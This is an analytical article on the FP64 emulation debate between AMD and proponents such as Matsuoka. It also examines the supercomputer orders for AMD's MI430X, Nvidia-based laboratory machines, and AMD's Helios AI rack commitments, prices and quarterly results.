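Nicholas Malaya, AMD's technical lead for exascale applications and a co-author of the November study, is the company's most prominent critic of emulation. He had already addressed the subject in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of FP64 Precision Arithmetic*, a 2025 talk at an Oak Ridge conference. In January 2026, according to Dataconomy, he said that emulation works well for well-conditioned problems but raised concerns about its accuracy on others.

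His own team's tests have since weakened part of that objection. Świrydowicz and colleagues traced the errors to badly scaled matrices rather than high condition numbers, and software can compensate for bad scaling by adding precision.

Lockwood notes that AMD has also objected to the memory that emulation needs, and the measured overhead of GEMMul8 supports the objection. Matsuoka proposes keeping the remainders on the chip, which would remove most of the extra storage, but he has not yet demonstrated this for the bandwidth-bound programs that need it most.

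In their November paper, Świrydowicz and colleagues name Matsuoka's series and describe it as claiming to replace native FP64 across scientific kernels. That description fits the title better than the September revision, which includes exceptions and a fallback to native FP64. They argue that most vector operations, reductions, stencils and sparse calculations "cannot be expressed as dense matrix multiplication". Taken literally, this is wrong for stencils and sparse matrices, since Matsuoka shows how to express both. AMD's tests don't show whether doing so is faster, because the team did not build a recast stencil or sparse solver.

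Matsuoka calls AMD's investment in native FP64 a coherent strategy and expects both kinds of hardware to coexist in the near term. He sees native FP64's remaining advantages as convenience for buyers and support for codes that nobody has adapted yet. That somewhat underrates native FP64. Adapting and validating a large simulation code is expensive, though he hopes AI tools will make the programming cheaper. Native FP64 also has the advantage on Rubin in his own model for every calculation in the table above.

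Both sides agree that cutting native FP64 can turn bandwidth-limited programs into arithmetic-limited ones, and that emulation works well for large dense matrix products. They disagree about whether programmers can recast other computations in this form efficiently enough to make up for the missing FP64 units.

Numerical analysts outside the chip companies are interested in emulation but cautious about it. *Performance and Numerical Aspects of Decompositional Factorizations with FP64 Floating-Point Emulation*, a 2025 study of matrix factorizations, describes a trade-off between accuracy and both speed and energy efficiency. It reports that the advantage of INT8 over FP64 grew from about 30-fold on Nvidia's Hopper chips to more than 100-fold on Blackwell, which makes the trade-off more attractive. Abdelfattah, Dongarra and colleagues concluded that emulation can't fully replace FP64 arithmetic.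 Dongarra is not hostile to the approach, since he wrote a 2024 survey of hardware trends with Bayraktar, Gunnels and Ernst of Nvidia. Their conclusion about emulation concerns the accuracy of scheme I and doesn't settle how fast a recast program could be.

A direct test would be to rewrite a stencil code from AMD's set, such as TeaLeaf or CloverLeaf, for FP8 units and compare it with the native version on the same B300. The HPCG run planned for Part 3 will be less decisive, because sparse matrix–vector products take up much of that benchmark and Matsuoka expects them to run faster in native FP64, given the current overhead of emulation.

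## Orders, prices and delivery dates

Laboratories can't wait for such a test, because they order supercomputers years before delivery. Four public machines will use the MI430X, and other laboratories have chosen Nvidia's chips. These choices are some evidence of what informed people expect, because the buyers have staff who know their own codes, and they usually see confidential specifications before they sign. But an order doesn't show how fast a chip is, especially one that AMD doesn't expect to have available before 2027. AMD's November study can't have influenced the buyers of the four MI430X machines, because they had all chosen the chip by then.

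### The four MI430X machines

Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is planned for 2028. AMD describes it as the US Department of Energy's next flagship system and part of the Genesis Mission, a national program for AI and high-performance computing. Its fields range from energy and biology to national security. AMD mentions AI training, inference and agents before simulation, and calls Discovery one of the country's first "AI factory" supercomputers. AMD does not give the machine's size.

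Alice Recoque will be France's first exascale supercomputer. AMD expects it to exceed one exaflop on HPL, which would take almost 5,300 GPUs at the chip's projected HPL rate. According to Techzine's *AMD and Eviden to build European exascale supercomputer*, it will be housed in a data center of CEA, a French state research organization. It should deliver 50 times the computing power of the current facilities for about five times the energy. The Star's *France's Eviden to build new supercomputer with AMD in European AI push* (2025) reports that Philippe Lavocat, head of the French computing agency GENCI, named AI models, climate modelling and medical research as its uses.

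The Herder supercomputer will go to HLRS, the high-performance computing center in Stuttgart, Germany. Peddie lists Herder among the four MI430X systems. It is probably also the machine that the Tom's Hardware article *HPE adopts AMD’s Helios rack architecture for 2026 AI systems* calls the first supercomputer to combine the MI430X with AMD's new Venice CPU.

LUMI-AI is the best documented of the four. EuroHPC, through which the EU and participating countries jointly buy supercomputers, signed the contract with the French company Bull on 31 August 2026. The machine will be in Kajaani, Finland, near the existing LUMI supercomputer. EuroHPC JU (2026) says LUMI-AI will mainly serve startups and small companies, but will also be open to other researchers, and should be available to users in 2027. The LUMI project's website gives the date as the second half of that year.

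LUMI-AI will have ten times the AI capacity of LUMI but slightly less than twice its capability in traditional high-performance computing. According to the project, this is because new GPU designs improve AI performance much faster than high-precision arithmetic. That is true even of the MI430X, which has by far the highest FP64 performance in AMD's range.

### Why they chose it

The European buyers hardly mention FP64 in their stated reasons, while AMD stresses the combination of AI and high-precision computing. Lavocat told Reuters that sovereignty was a main request from EuroHPC and the French government. Since the GPUs and CPUs are American, this presumably refers to who builds and controls the machine. Bull, which says it designs and manufactures in Europe, supplies the platform and BXI network for both Alice Recoque and LUMI-AI. LUMI says on its site that the AMD processors are flexible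 across workloads.

Past purchases may also have influenced the choice of AMD. Frontier at Oak Ridge, LUMI in Finland and GENCI's Adastra all use AMD's MI250X, and Hunter at HLRS uses the MI300A. All four buyers therefore have codes that already run on AMD's GPUs and staff who know its software. Moving to Nvidia would take them time, whatever they thought of emulation.

Still, the new machine's buyers must have cared somewhat about FP64, because they chose the MI430X over AMD's MI455X, which is over four times as fast in FP4. LUMI scores about 380 PFLOPS on HPL. To score nearly double that, the new machine would need roughly 4,000 MI430X chips at AMD's projected rate. The same number of MI455X chips would have a combined native FP64 peak of 20 PFLOPS, about a twentieth of LUMI's HPL score. A center that runs simulations would be very unlikely to accept that, even in a machine meant mainly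 for AI.

The comparison with Rubin is closer. Four thousand Rubin GPUs would have 132 PFLOPS of native FP64, or 800 PFLOPS in large matrix multiplications if the center accepted emulation. They would also be almost four times as fast as the MI430X machine in FP4. The Finnish center may have chosen the MI430X because it doesn't trust emulation for its codes, or because Bull made a better offer with AMD's chips.

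The timing of the orders also limits their value as evidence about the FP64 figures. AMD and Eviden, then the computing brand of the French company Atos, announced Alice Recoque in November 2025, half a year before AMD published any FP64 speed for the chip, so GENCI must have relied on private figures or on performance guarantees in the contract.

### Why €387.8 million gives no price per GPU

The LUMI-AI contract is worth €387.8 million. EuroHPC pays half, and the six countries behind the project pay the rest. Marchandon says in *Europe expands AI computing network with €390 million order from France's Bull* that it is the largest contract Bull has ever won. The French state bought the whole company a few months earlier for a similar sum, at most €404 million.

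Peddie calls this the only public price anchor for AMD's accelerators, but warns that it can't be used to work out a price per GPU. The contract doesn't specify the number of accelerators. It also covers delivery, installation and maintenance, and the machine includes EPYC CPUs, storage from IBM and networking from Bull and Nokia. Even if the number of GPUs were known, one would have to guess how much of the money went to each part.

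Dividing the cost by the estimated 4,000 GPUs gives about €97,000 per GPU, including its share of the rest of the system. A rough check against Alice Recoque gives about €105,000 per GPU, based on 5,300 GPUs and Techzine's figure of €554 million for the whole project. *AMD, Eviden to build Europe’s second exascale supercomputer* (2025) puts the total at €544 million. The two per-GPU results are close, but both depend on AMD's unconfirmed HPL projection. If the chip is slower than projected, Bull will need more of them to reach the promised performance, and the cost per GPU will be lower than these estimates.

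Exchange rates add a smaller uncertainty. Peddie converts the LUMI-AI contract to $427 million and Marchandon to $449 million, a difference of 5%.

### Laboratories that chose Nvidia

The Department of Energy buys from both AMD and Nvidia. In 2025 it announced Solstice, a machine for Argonne National Laboratory with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, and Doudna, the successor to NERSC's Perlmutter, which will use Vera Rubin. It has also chosen Vera Rubin for two machines at Los Alamos. Although Discovery will use the MI430X, the department does not seem to have decided that all its scientific machines need a chip like it.

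The FP64 throughput of these machines depends heavily on the exact chip, and "Blackwell" covers both the B200 and the B300. A hundred thousand B200s would have a combined native FP64 peak of 4 exaflops, compared with only 0.13 exaflops for the same number of B300s.

Doudna is the more interesting case because NERSC has measured what its users run. At the median intensity of their FP64 vector work, 3.2 operations per byte, the roofline ceiling is 33 TFLOPS on a Rubin GPU and about 5 on one of Perlmutter's A100s, so users would get more than six times the speed per GPU without any emulation. The MI430X's ceiling at that intensity is about 75 TFLOPS, 2.3 times Rubin's. A laboratory can knowingly give up FP64 performance and still find the cheaper or more AI-capable chip good enough.

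Some buyers of Nvidia's chips are also working on emulation. The Texas Advanced Computing Center, where researchers ran the materials code LSMS with emulated FP64, chose Blackwell GPUs for its next large system, Horizon. In 2025, RIKEN picked Nvidia as its partner for FugakuNEXT, the successor to Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, planned for around 2030. Matsuoka directs the RIKEN center that will run FugakuNEXT. He has nothing to sell, but the success of the machine may depend partly on emulation working well.

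### Helios: commitments and deliveries

The orders for Helios are much larger. In its results for the third quarter of 2025, AMD listed an agreement with OpenAI for 6 gigawatts of GPUs, with the first gigawatt to start in the second half of 2026. It also listed 50,000 GPUs for the cloud company Oracle, starting in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's deal is for up to 2 gigawatts. By July 2026, AMD had also named Meta, Microsoft, the Saudi company HUMAIN and several smaller cloud providers as customers.

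AI companies measure chip orders in gigawatts because electricity limits how much they can install. At 225 to 245 kW per rack, a gigawatt can power 4,100 to 4,400 Helios racks, or about 300,000 GPUs. The number would be lower if the gigawatt also has to power cooling and other equipment. Anthropic's "up to 2 gigawatts" is a maximum, so the company could take much less.

Deliveries so far are a small part of these commitments. *Helios marks AMD's biggest AI infrastructure push yet* (Singal, 2026) described an early deployment at Microsoft in July. The same week, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that shipments would begin by the end of the third quarter. On the 3 November earnings call, AMD's chief executive Lisa Su said the company had shipped the MI455X in volume during that quarter. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC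 Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had their first Helios racks running. *AMD expands server CPU ambitions* (Hsiao, 2026) also mentions the first Helios shipments to bring in revenue.

Peddie says that the server maker Supermicro began shipping Helios systems in early November. This is consistent with Su's account if the five large customers got their racks earlier by another route. Su expected deployments to rise substantially in the fourth quarter as Supermicro, HPE, Dell, Lenovo and others started shipping.

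These shipments partly settle an earlier dispute over whether Helios would be late, since the first racks arrived within the period AMD had promised in 2025. Whether mass production is on schedule is harder to judge, because "in volume" doesn't specify a quantity, and a few racks at each of five companies would fit Su's description. The roughly 3 gigawatts that AMD's customers plan to install in 2027 will be a much harder test. When asked whether customers would have the money and land for this, Su said AMD knows which data centers the GPUs will go to.

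### Rack prices and AMD's results

AMD publishes no selling price per GPU. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gives a price of $5 to 5.5 million for a whole Helios rack. That comes to $69,000 to $76,000 per MI455X, including its share of the CPUs, switches and cooling. This is a press figure for the 432 GB version, and a customer buying thousands of racks probably pays a different price. The MI450X has no public price. AMD's product page lists its launch date as 12 November 2026 but gives no availability date.

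AMD's latest results mostly predate the Helios ramp. Third-quarter revenue was $13.4 billion, up 45% from a year earlier (Blackwood, *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*, 2026). The data center business brought in $8.5 billion, up 97%, and its operating profit grew faster, to $2.9 billion (凤凰网, *AMD第三季度营收133.8亿美元同比增45%，数据中心营收增97%*, 2026). Peddie points out that AMD doesn't separate Instinct GPUs from EPYC server CPUs in the data center figures.

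Su said that server sales to both cloud companies and other enterprises more than doubled. AMD's data center business as a whole grew by 97%, so the rest of it, which is mainly GPUs, must have grown by less than that. CPUs were probably a stronger source of growth in the quarter than AI accelerators.

AMD forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3%. Analysts had expected $16.23 billion on average, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Forecasts 66% Fourth-Quarter Revenue Growth on Data Center Demand* (2026). The forecast is $3.6 billion above third-quarter revenue. If that increase came entirely from additional Helios racks at Mujtaba's price, it would pay for about 700 racks, which draw around 165 megawatts, or about a sixth of OpenAI's first gigawatt.

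The plans for 2027 are much larger. Three gigawatts of Helios at the same price would cost $61 to 73 billion, about as much as AMD's annual revenue at the fourth-quarter rate. AMD would not receive all of this, since other companies supply parts of the rack and some of the power may go to other equipment. Even so, AI customers would dominate AMD's business if they carried out their plans.

### Two markets of very different size

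Supercomputer orders are small compared with these. The counts below for the two European machines are the estimates from AMD's HPL projection, and the counts for Helios assume that all the power goes to the racks.

| Order | GPUs, approximately |
|---|---|
| LUMI-AI | 4,000 |
| Alice Recoque | 5,300 |
| Oracle's order of 2025 | 50,000 |
| OpenAI's first gigawatt | 300,000 |
| Helios plans for 2027 (3 gigawatts) | 900,000 |

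LUMI-AI and Alice Recoque together would fill about 130 Helios racks. Discovery will probably be bigger than either. Frontier, its predecessor as Oak Ridge's flagship, has almost 38,000 GPUs. If Discovery had as many, the three new machines together would still need slightly fewer GPUs than Oracle ordered at once. The two European projects cost about €940 million, or $1.1 billion at Marchandon's exchange rate. That is an eighth of AMD's data center revenue for the third quarter, and AMD will get only part of it, over several years.

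Because the two markets are so unequal, AMD could not reasonably put a large amount of FP64 into every accelerator. A company that buys 300,000 GPUs to run language models never uses FP64, so it would not accept a design that gives up more than three quarters of its FP4 speed to provide it. Developing a second chip costs more, but it spares each group of customers from paying for circuits that only the other needs.

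It is uncertain whether the MI430X will earn back its development cost. If AMD sold 50,000 at $70,000 each, roughly one GPU's share of the price of a Helios rack, it would take in $3.5 billion over perhaps two or three years. That could be enough if the MI430X shares most of its package with the MI455X and needs only new compute dies, as seems likely. If AMD had to design the whole package, the business case would be much weaker. The MI430X may also help AMD win government customers who then buy its CPUs and AI racks, but the value of those sales is hard to estimate.

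AMD seems to be aiming beyond the traditional laboratories. In its May post, AMD recommended the MI430X for supercomputing and for "AI Gigafactories", which are very large, publicly supported AI centers. EuroHPC opened a call for tenders at the end of July to select the groups that will build and run such centers in the EU. For these buyers, the MI430X competes with AMD's own MI455X as well as with Nvidia, and choosing the MI430X would mean accepting much slower AI in return for FP64. LUMI-AI's buyers made that choice, but they serve a large community of scientists.
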